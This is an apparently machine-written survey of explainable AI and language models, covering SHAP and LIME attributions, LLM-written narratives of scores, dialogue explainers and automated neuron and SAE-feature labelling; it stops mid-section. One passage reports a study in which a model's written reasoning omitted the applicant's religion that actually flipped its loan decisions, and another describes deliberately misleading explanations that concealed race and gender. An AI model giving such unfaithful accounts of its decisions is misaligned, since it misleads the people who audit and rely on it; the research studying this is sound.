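# Explainable AI and Large Language Models: How Each Is Used to Improve the Other

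## What it means to explain a model, and the two roles of language models

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people. It usually deals with high-stakes decisions, such as scoring loan applicants, reading medical scans or estimating whether a defendant will appear for trial, where the people responsible for the outcome cannot tell what the model's output is based on. Large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have two roles in XAI. Researchers use them to explain other models because they write fluent prose. Researchers also apply explanation methods to LLMs, which are themselves very hard to understand, to find their faults and train them better.

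### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is a long calculation carried out by units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Engineers choose the network's layout, then a training procedure sets the weights, often billions of them, through many small adjustments that reduce the network's error on example data. No one writes down rules for it to follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

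The owner of a network can inspect every weight but has no labels explaining what the weights do. The network would be easier to explain if each neuron represented one concept, such as the colour blue or unpaid debt. Some neurons roughly do, but many respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, so listing what each neuron responds to explains little.

In *Usable XAI*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute the added difficulty of explaining LLMs to the models' size and the open-ended tasks they perform. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so there is a definite output to explain, but an LLM can express the same verdict on a film in many different sentences. Many older explanation methods have no obvious way to handle that variety.

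### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An *intrinsically interpretable model* has a structure that itself shows how it reaches an output. The textbook case is the linear model:

$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is an input variable, such as income or existing debt, and $a_0$ is a baseline. The sign of each coefficient $k$ gives the direction in which that variable pushes the output, and its size gives the strength. Small decision trees are readable in a similar way. But input variables can be correlated, as income and postcode are, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) explains that the coefficients are then no longer a reliable guide to what each variable contributes.

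Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs some words of a text more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

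Many researchers also believe that readability trades off against accuracy, with linear models and small decision trees the most readable and deep networks the most accurate.

A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that someone applies to a finished model, here called the *target model*. The commonest kind gives every input variable an *attribution score*, a number for how much that variable raised or lowered the output. The simplest recipe is to disturb one variable at a time and watch the model's confidence:

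$$a_n = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_n)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{y}$ is the model's output, and $\tilde{x}_n$ is the same input with the $n$-th variable masked or altered. If a loan model predicts refusal with probability 0.80, but 0.55 when the income field is blank, income scores 0.25. For text, the variables are words, so the method needs one extra run of the model per word, and it wrongly treats the words as independent.

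Scores like these do not show how the model used the variable, and they depend on the method. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Experimenters have also found that some methods hardly respond to changes in the model's weights, so their explanations cannot reveal much about the model.

(The vocabulary is loose. Some writers, among them Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, keep "interpretability" for models that people can understand directly and "explainability" for secondary methods. Many others use the two words interchangeably.)

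### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank's letter gives the applicant's low income as the reason. Her income is low, and banks do reject people for that. An auditor then reruns the application with a higher income, and the model still rejects it. When the auditor restores the original income and changes only the postcode, the model approves the application, so the postcode decided the case.

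The letter was plausible but not faithful. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what caused the target model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it.

The letter's mistake is easy to make because income and postcode are correlated in most cities. An explanation that mentions only income will therefore match the model's output nearly every time. Researchers call this agreement *fidelity*, and many post hoc methods are designed to maximise it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that even perfect fidelity does not guarantee that an explanation identifies the cause of the model's output. In its construction, two variables are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$. The model outputs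 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation is a rule that outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. Their outputs always match, but the explanation relies on a variable that the model does not use.

They then tested this by building a bail model whose rules used race and gender and asking 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the real rules or one of three explanations. All three explanations matched the model's decisions at least 97% of the time.

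| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal-record variables | 10% |
| Explanation with neither race and gender nor the two record variables students most wanted | 70% |
| Explanation with those two record variables and no race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to be explained by the small sample. It appeared even though the experimenters had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

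Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, but the same gap can appear without that intent when an LLM explains its own decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute, and read the step-by-step reasoning each model wrote before its verdict. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either case. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

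Across 2,500 synthetic applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by a small amount, 3.7 percentage points. The LLM-written edits may sometimes have changed more than that one attribute (a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for similar reasons). But when the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason, so someone reading only the reasoning would usually have missed the effect.

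So people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. They also reject user performance as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answers.

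The remaining option is to change the input and see how the output changes. One approach is to erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that prove influential when a second LLM edits them in the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a looser standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs count as related. The bank's letter passes easily if low income and a poor postcode always occur together, and fails only when someone tests an applicant who has one without the other.

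Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for one region of the possible inputs.

### Inside a language model

Most of the methods that explain LLMs work on their internal numbers, and a few terms are enough to follow them.

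A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a series of *layers*, which update the numbers partly by using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the result to predict the next token. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called an *activation*.

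An *internal feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers mostly look for directions because single neurons often mix several concepts. The superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation for this mixing, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that mixed neurons can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for every concept.

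A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller-scale network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $h$ as a combination of a few internal features from a large learned set:

$$h \approx Dz, \quad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero}$$

The columns of $D$ are the features, and $z$ records how strongly each one is present. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should learn, and the features it learns have no labels.

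A *probe*, by contrast, starts from a named property, such as whether a statement is false. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict that property from a model's activations. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the model uses it. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Researchers can use it to control a model and to test what causes a behaviour. If adding the "refusal" direction makes a model refuse, that direction has some influence on refusals, although other parts of the network may too.

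### Two directions of help

Two surveys from 2024 did much to set out the relation between XAI and LLMs as traffic in both directions. Wu and colleagues started from a complaint, that researchers produced explanations and then seldom did anything with them. They listed ten strategies for putting explanations to use. In seven of them, explanation methods help language models:

- diagnosing a model by attributing its output to words of the prompt
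- interpreting the model's components, and improving it on that basis
- tracing an output back to the training examples behind it
- using explanations to check and improve security, privacy, fairness, toxicity and truthfulness
- prompting the model to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting)
- supplying explicit outside knowledge in the prompt
- adding explanations to training data

In the other three, language models help with explanation. An LLM can turn scores and other technical output into prose that a layperson can follow. It can help design systems that are interpretable from the start. It can also stand in for people, either by labeling data for an explainable model or by judging finished explanations. A language model that writes the explanation of another model is called an *explainer model*.

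The list uses a broad definition of explanation. Retrieving a document and pasting it into a prompt makes an answer easier to check, but it explains little about the network. The two roles also require different qualities in an explanation. An explainer model writes for readers, which favours plausibility, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) warns that the demand for user-friendly interfaces may be making explanations more plausible but less faithful. An engineer repairing a language model needs a faithful explanation, because a convincing one that points to the wrong component leads to the wrong repair.

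In *XAI meets LLMs*, Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2024) searched leading AI journals and computer-science preprints up to October 2023 for papers that matched keywords from both fields. They found 1,030 papers, judged 233 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and reviewed the 35 of those with the most citations per year. They sorted these into application papers, which generate explanations, and discussion papers, which do not. They divided the application papers into "To Explain", for work on how LLMs operate, and "As Feature", for work that uses LLM-written explanations in another task, such as training a smaller model, and the discussion papers into "Issues" and "Benchmark and Metrics".

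"To Explain" was the largest group, with 17 of the 35 papers. Cambria and colleagues nonetheless concluded that most of the work was aimed at better task performance, with interpretability as a by-product, and that only a few papers developed explanation methods for LLM-based systems. Both can be true because "To Explain" includes work that mainly improves performance. In one method, for example, a model compares several chains of its own reasoning, and the main result is better question answering. Ranking papers by citations also favours what was popular in 2023, so the proportions reflect that period.

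Research that uses explanation to improve language models has grown considerably since then. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 papers on finding the parts of an LLM responsible for a behaviour and intervening on them to make models safer, more capable or more efficient. Barez and colleagues are more sceptical about the safety aim, writing that many studies assume, largely without testing it, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

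## Turning attribution scores into written explanations

A model with dozens of input variables yields dozens of attribution scores, and many of the people who have to act on a prediction struggle to read them. An explainer model can turn the scores into a paragraph, and *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) came with an early open-source program that did this by prompting GPT-4. A full pipeline has four steps:

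1. The target model produces an output, such as a loan applicant's risk of default.
2. An attribution method scores each input variable.
3. The explainer model receives the largest scores, the variables' values and a short description of the task, and writes a narrative.
4. A checker compares the narrative with the scores, and the system revises or withholds a narrative that fails.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

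Most of these pipelines use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a post hoc method that borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Its scores obey an additive identity:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the target model's output, $\phi_0$ is a baseline (roughly the average output over many inputs), and $\phi_i$ is the score of the $i$-th variable. Suppose a bank's model has a baseline default risk of 0.20. For one applicant, debt scores +0.15, income −0.05 and late payments +0.04, so the model's output is

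$$0.20 + 0.15 - 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.34$$

Many sets of scores would add up to 0.34. SHAP picks one with this formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\right]$$

$F$ is the set of all variables, and $f(x_S)$ is the output when the model receives only the variables in $S$. In the loan example, each missing variable can take a typical applicant's value. The formula is then equivalent to replacing these typical values with the applicant's real ones, one at a time and in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when variable $i$ is replaced.

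Suppose the model treats heavy debt and late payments together as especially risky. Revealing the debt raises the output by 0.13 if the late payments are unknown and by 0.17 if they are known. Each case occurs in half of the orders in which the features can be revealed, so debt's score is the average, 0.15. Late payments add 0.02 if the debt is unknown and 0.06 if it is known, which averages to 0.04. Income lowers the output by 0.05 in every order.

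### Good and bad narratives

A good narrative for this applicant might read: "The model estimates a 34% risk of default, compared with a baseline of 20%. Debt matters most and adds 15 percentage points. Income lowers the estimate by 5 points, and late payments raise it by 4." Three bad ones are just as easy to write:

| Narrative | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Debt adds 15 points, and her income adds another 5." | Reversed sign: income lowered the estimate |
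| "Her late payments are the main reason, followed by her debt." | Wrong ranking: debt counted for nearly four times as much |
| "Debt adds 15 points because she has been borrowing to pay her bills." | Invented cause: the scores contain nothing about why she borrowed |

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a checker that finds the first two faults. An LLM extracts the rank, sign and value that the narrative gives for each variable. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. He and Martens call a narrative without mismatches "faithful", which assumes that the scores are faithful to the target model. It is safer to say that such a narrative matches the scores.

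The invented cause passes this check because debt has the right rank, sign and value. Such causes are also hard to rule out without making the text worse. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes plain descriptions, which restate the scores in prose, from narratives, which add context and link causes to effects. The added reasoning makes a narrative easier to follow, and it has to come from the explainer model's general knowledge. *How good is my story?* (2024) tried to test these additions with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. He and Martens repeated the test, but the results were uninformative. Even an informative test of this kind would favour familiar stories, such as borrowing to pay bills.

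### Narrating existing scores

In an early test reported in *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the top three SHAP scores for six predictions about house prices and students' results. Each model wrote 90 narratives, which the researchers graded for correctness from 0 (an outright error) to 2 (no errors). GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21 and GPT-4 averaged 1.79. The researchers thought narratives used for high-stakes decisions would need to consistently score 2.

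The follow-up paper, *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o both to write narratives and to grade them. The grader's assessment of accuracy matched human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives. At first, the grader regularly missed a reversed sign when the number beside it was correct, so the prompt now explicitly warns about this error.

With a basic prompt and no sample texts, every narrative passed the accuracy check, but the prose was stiff and long. Adding one hand-written sample fixed the style but cut the average accuracy score to 82% of the maximum. Some of that drop came from grading errors. The grader failed every narrative in one set of malware predictions, probably because the sample texts used words like "larger" and the grader had no figures for a typical file to check them against. It also failed a narrative that correctly reported the scores for a mushroom,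 which Zytek and colleagues speculate was due to caution about poison.

Newer models copy scores almost perfectly when the task is narrow. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained two models to predict loan defaults. For each model, they gave three LLMs the ranked variables for 500 loans and asked them only to return the same ranking. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, where an LLM changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in a variable's name. The outputs were bare lists, so the test does not show whether the LLMs would report signs or reasons correctly.

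Prose leaves more room for mistakes. In a study by He and Martens, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 narratives, each covering four variables, on subjects from exam results to strokes. He and Martens used the worst of four runs as the starting point. In that run, 31 narratives had at least one mismatch. The narratives gave the correct rank 90% of the time, the correct sign 96% and the correct value 99%. A narrator then revised them using the list of mismatches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and checker, 3 narratives still failed after revision. When five LLMs voted on what each narrative claimed, that number fell to 1, and one other configuration reached zero.

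These figures come from the same kind of checker that guided the revisions, so they could leave out mismatches that the checker cannot detect. He and Martens did not look for such mismatches, though an earlier validation of a similar checker had found none. In most of the errors they did examine, the checker misread vague wording such as "slightly" and "minor" and reported mismatches that did not exist.

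Two of the failures are more informative about LLMs than the totals are. In one, the SHAP table showed that a *lack* of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered it. The narrative therefore left out the kind of odd result an auditor would most want to know about. The other failure occurred when He and Martens added an agent only to improve the flow of the text. The agent suggested grouping similar variables, or flipping a sign to fit common sense, and 28 of the 100 narratives ended with mismatches, barely fewer than at the start.

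### Conversations that run explanation tools

A narrative covers one prediction, and the reader cannot ask it a follow-up question. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a dialogue system that takes such questions. A language model translates the user's question into a command, such as selecting a group of patients, changing a variable or ranking the variables by importance. Ordinary software then runs the command on the model being explained and puts the result into a fixed template.

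Suppose the loan applicant asks what her risk would be with a typical payment record. A reader of the good narrative would subtract 4 points from 34% and get 30%. A dialogue system would get the model's actual estimate, 28%, by changing the payment variable and rerunning the model. The estimate is lower because late payments add 6 points for someone with her debt.

The language model never writes the answer, so it cannot invent a figure. But it can translate the question into the wrong command, and then the user gets a correct answer to a different question. Slack and colleagues tested this on 536 questions about credit, diabetes and reoffending, most of them reworded by crowd workers. Their best model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of the questions, depending on the dataset. For questions that combined operations in a way absent from its training data, the range was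 24% to 51%.

*LLMCheckup* (2024) applied the design to explaining language models. *CoXQL* (2024) tested seven LLMs with up to 70 billion parameters on explanation requests, and none of them correctly translated "Top 3 important features for id 3!". Accuracy has since improved a lot. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a system for energy-consumption models, achieved 94% and 93% exact matches with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of 100 requests. These sets differ from TalkToModel's, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

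Some newer systems drop the templates as well. In *SimXAI* (2026), a small LLM with 8 billion parameters calls the explanation tools and writes the reply itself. The replies usually preserved what the tools had returned. But the system can still hallucinate, so these free-form replies again need a checker.

### Inferring the important variables directly

An explainer model could also work without an attribution method. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) made small random changes to an input, ran the target model on the altered copies and put 16 of the results into a prompt. They labelled the variables A, B, C and so on, so the LLM could not use prior knowledge of credit or crime and had to rank the variables from the pattern alone. If debt were variable A, the LLM would need to identify from the results that the output mostly changed when A did.

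They scored the rankings in two ways. For a logistic regression, whose coefficients can be read directly, they counted how many of the top variables agreed. For neural networks, they perturbed the top-ranked variables and measured how much the output changed, then did the same for the remaining variables. If the ranking is good, the output should change a lot when the top-ranked variables are perturbed and only a little when the others are.

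LIME is a post hoc method that fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs near one input. On the neural networks, GPT-4 did about as well as LIME when LIME also had only 16 altered copies, instead of its normal 1,000 in these tests. On the logistic regression, LIME was almost perfect, and GPT-4 did worse than LIME but better than SHAP. GPT-4's lead over SHAP is less impressive than it sounds, because SHAP can disagree with a linear model's coefficients without being wrong. For such a model, a SHAP score depends on both the coefficient and how far the person's value lies from the average.

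Geng and colleagues tested LLMs in a way closer to how a bank employee might use a chatbot. They gave the LLMs the real variable names, the applicant's data, the loan's outcome and the predicted risk, with no altered copies, and asked them to name the four most important of 24 variables. Without examples, the LLMs' choices agreed with the reference scores 6% to 23% of the time, compared with 17% for random picks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than chance on the logistic regression, at 6% and 7%.

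Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18% to 52%. The gains were smaller for the more complex target model, where the important variables change more from one applicant to the next. Geng and colleagues suspect that the LLMs relied on general ideas about credit risk. If so, the LLMs would list common reasons for lending decisions, whether or not those reasons affected the target model's prediction.

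| Design | Job of the language model | Typical error | Best result from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrating scores | Rewrites scores as prose | Wrong rank or sign, or an invented cause | No mismatches found in 100 narratives, in one of many configurations (He and Martens) |
| Dialogue with tools | Translates a question into a command | Correct answer to a different question | 93–94% of requests translated exactly (*Explainability Assistant*) |
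| Direct inference | Ranks the variables itself | Reasons that are common in general but wrong for this model | Up to 52% of the top four variables correct (Geng and colleagues) |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. Still, the evidence favours keeping a formal attribution method in the pipeline. The case for direct inference depends on giving the LLM altered copies of the input, and anyone who can run the target model on those copies can also run LIME on it.

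### What readers gain

People like written explanations. In the pilot study from *LLMs for XAI*, 12 of 20 participants preferred the narratives and 4 preferred bar charts. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested seven kinds of explanation chart and found that adding LLM-written text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Both increases were larger for people with less experience of XAI. These are people's own ratings, so they don't show whether people understood the model better.

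Dialogue systems have also helped users answer questions about models. Slack and colleagues asked 45 health workers questions about a diabetes model. The workers used TalkToModel for half of the questions and a point-and-click dashboard for the rest. Excluding questions they gave up on, they answered 91.8% correctly with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. They also gave up less often with TalkToModel. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. *SimXAI* also improved users' task performance when it replaced the conversational part of an older system.

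In the TalkToModel study, though, participants had to find answers that both interfaces contained, typically to questions like whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. The results are much weaker when people have to decide whether to *follow* a prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment in which people made classification decisions with help from an LLM. Narratives made little difference to accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone, however persuasive they were.

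In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied written narratives of SHAP scores for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. When estimating the size of the forecast's error, the two LLMs were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. Narratives did not clearly improve accuracy on three other tasks either.

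In one of these, some of the LLM judges received a narrative about a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. They may be right, but the effect of the wrong narrative fell just short of statistical significance, and LLM judges' responses are weak evidence of how people would respond.

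Explanations can lead readers to over-rely on a model, accepting its predictions even when they are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a pre-registered experiment, found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, including the incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this over-reliance, presumably because they gave readers a reason to doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found clear over-reliance among 306 people making loan decisions with conversational explanations, one version of which used GPT-4.

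Readers are also poor at spotting bad explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews a study in which people who saw one response at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Much of this work on reliance concerns language models explaining their own answers, which raises further problems. But readers see a similarly fluent paragraph when a model explains attribution scores, and fixing the explainer model's inconsistencies would remove one of the few warning signs that seem to work.

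### When the scores are wrong

The checkers in Explingo and in He and Martens's system compare the narrative with the attribution scores, without using the target model. A narrative that repeats errors in the scores can therefore pass every check and still mislead readers.

The loan narrative already has one such fault. The score of 4 points for late payments is accurate, but it is an average over situations in which they add 2 or 6 points, and only the 6 applies to this applicant. SHAP has more trouble when variables are correlated. To estimate the model's output without the applicant's income, SHAP substitutes other people's incomes, which creates some combinations of income, debt and postcode that hardly exist. The scores then depend partly on the model's output for these unrealistic applicants.

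*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effects of steering each feature. The size of the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28), but their signs showed no reliable relation to the direction of the effects. Someone reading a narrative that copied every sign correctly would therefore have learned almost nothing about which way each feature pushed. SHAP may well do better on ordinary tabular models, since internal features are a harder case than inputs such as a loan applicant's income, and the correlations also varied with how many tokens the researchers steered.

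Even good scores explain only how the model used its input data. In their last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the electricity data, making past consumption too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. SHAP scored the corrupted values as usual, and the explainer models described those scores as if they made sense, although an LLM has presumably learned that heating uses more power in winter. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when given no narrative and only 15% when given one.

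Some of these problems can be fixed. TalkToModel computes five explanations for each prediction, four from LIME and one from SHAP. It then changes the variables that each explanation ranks highest and keeps the explanation whose variables affect the output most. This at least tests the scores against the target model, although all five explanations could share a fault. For corrupted or unusual inputs, Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing readers a separate warning, based on the range of the training data, before the narrative.

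## Labelling a model's internal features with a language model

The neurons inside a language model have no names, unlike the variables, such as debt or late payments, that an explainer model receives when it narrates SHAP scores. To find out what one neuron responds to, a person has to read many passages on which it *fires* (takes a value above zero) and look for a pattern. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, so researchers used another language model to read the passages and look for patterns.

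### Explain, simulate and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out a method with four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the target model and record the neuron's value on every token.
2. Show the explainer model (GPT-4) the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, and ask for a short label, such as "days of the week".
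3. Give the label to a second model, the simulator, with ten excerpts but without the recorded values. Five of the excerpts make the neuron fire strongly and five are random. The simulator predicts the neuron's value on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real values. This is the label's score.

With $a_t$ as the real value on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ as the prediction, and bars for averages, the score is

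$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Suppose the text is "meeting every Wednesday evening" and the neuron's real values are (0, 0, 8, 2). From the label "days of the week", the simulator predicts (0, 1, 9, 0). Both lists average 2.5, and the score is

$$r = \frac{47}{\sqrt{43 \times 57}} \approx 0.95$$

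"Wednesday" alone contributes 35.75 of the 47 in the numerator. The simulator did not predict the neuron's response to "evening", but this lowered the score only slightly because the response was weak.

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons. When it announced the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly, and that most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. Larger explainer models wrote better labels, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

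Even the highest-scoring labels had large errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored 0.8 or more, which made up about 0.6% of the total. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of these words or phrases. The researchers also collected text on which the neuron fired, and the labels covered only 50% of it. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

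Huang and colleagues show how a label can be this wrong and still score well. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. But the five strong excerpts all contain "2000", so the error can only show up if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of this is

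$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The audit strictly counted any value above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had seen only the strongest examples when it wrote the labels. This difference may account for some of the text the labels failed to cover, but it does not explain why the neuron did not fire on 36% of the words they did cover.

### Cheaper tests for SAE features

No short label can accurately describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate those concepts. (They may not fully succeed: Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove for a simplified setting that SAEs generally fail to recover single-concept features unless each concept is extremely rare.)

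An SAE can have millions of features, and simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a cheaper pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a label based on 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which a feature fires. They put the cost at $200 per million labels. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

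Paulo and colleagues also replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. One of their features fires on words like "return", "retreat" and "back", and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. There are two main ways to test such a label:

- **Detection.** A scorer model reads the label and a whole excerpt, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. It should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks".
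- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. It should accept a mark on "retreat" and reject one on "pizzas".

Each test catches errors that the other misses. For example, a feature might fire on "the" only in legal documents but be labelled "the word 'the'". This label scores well in fuzzing, because the scorer accepts the marked "the" in a contract and rejects random marks elsewhere. It scores badly in detection, because almost every excerpt contains "the" and the scorer accepts nearly all of them.

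Paulo and colleagues compared the tests' scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The costs below are for scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 2024 prices.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |

SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. Labels from Llama scored about as well as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, so a stronger explainer model was not the obvious way to improve them. The choice of examples made more difference. Given only the strongest activations, the explainer produced specific labels that failed on weaker ones, while examples from the whole range led to broader labels that were sometimes too vague to be useful.

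These tests also use a far higher proportion of activating text than a reader would meet in practice. A typical SAE feature fires in less than 0.01% of contexts, but Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. A label would look good on this test if the scorer used it to recognise 90% of the activating excerpts and wrongly accepted 5% of the others. But in a million ordinary excerpts, a feature with a firing rate of 0.01% would fire in only about 100. The scorer would find about 90 of those and wrongly accept about 50,000 others.

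Random sampling has a different problem, because it can miss the rare text that activates a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a random sample would probably contain neither and could not test the label.

Zhang and Wang also object to giving every feature equal weight when averaging scores, because a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Across the SAEs they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features each, the ten features that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An unweighted average can therefore overstate how much of a model's activity the labels explain.

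### How stable the scores are

Researchers use these scores to compare SAE designs, which only makes sense if a feature gets a similar score each time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the label, one at a time. They then measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

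$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

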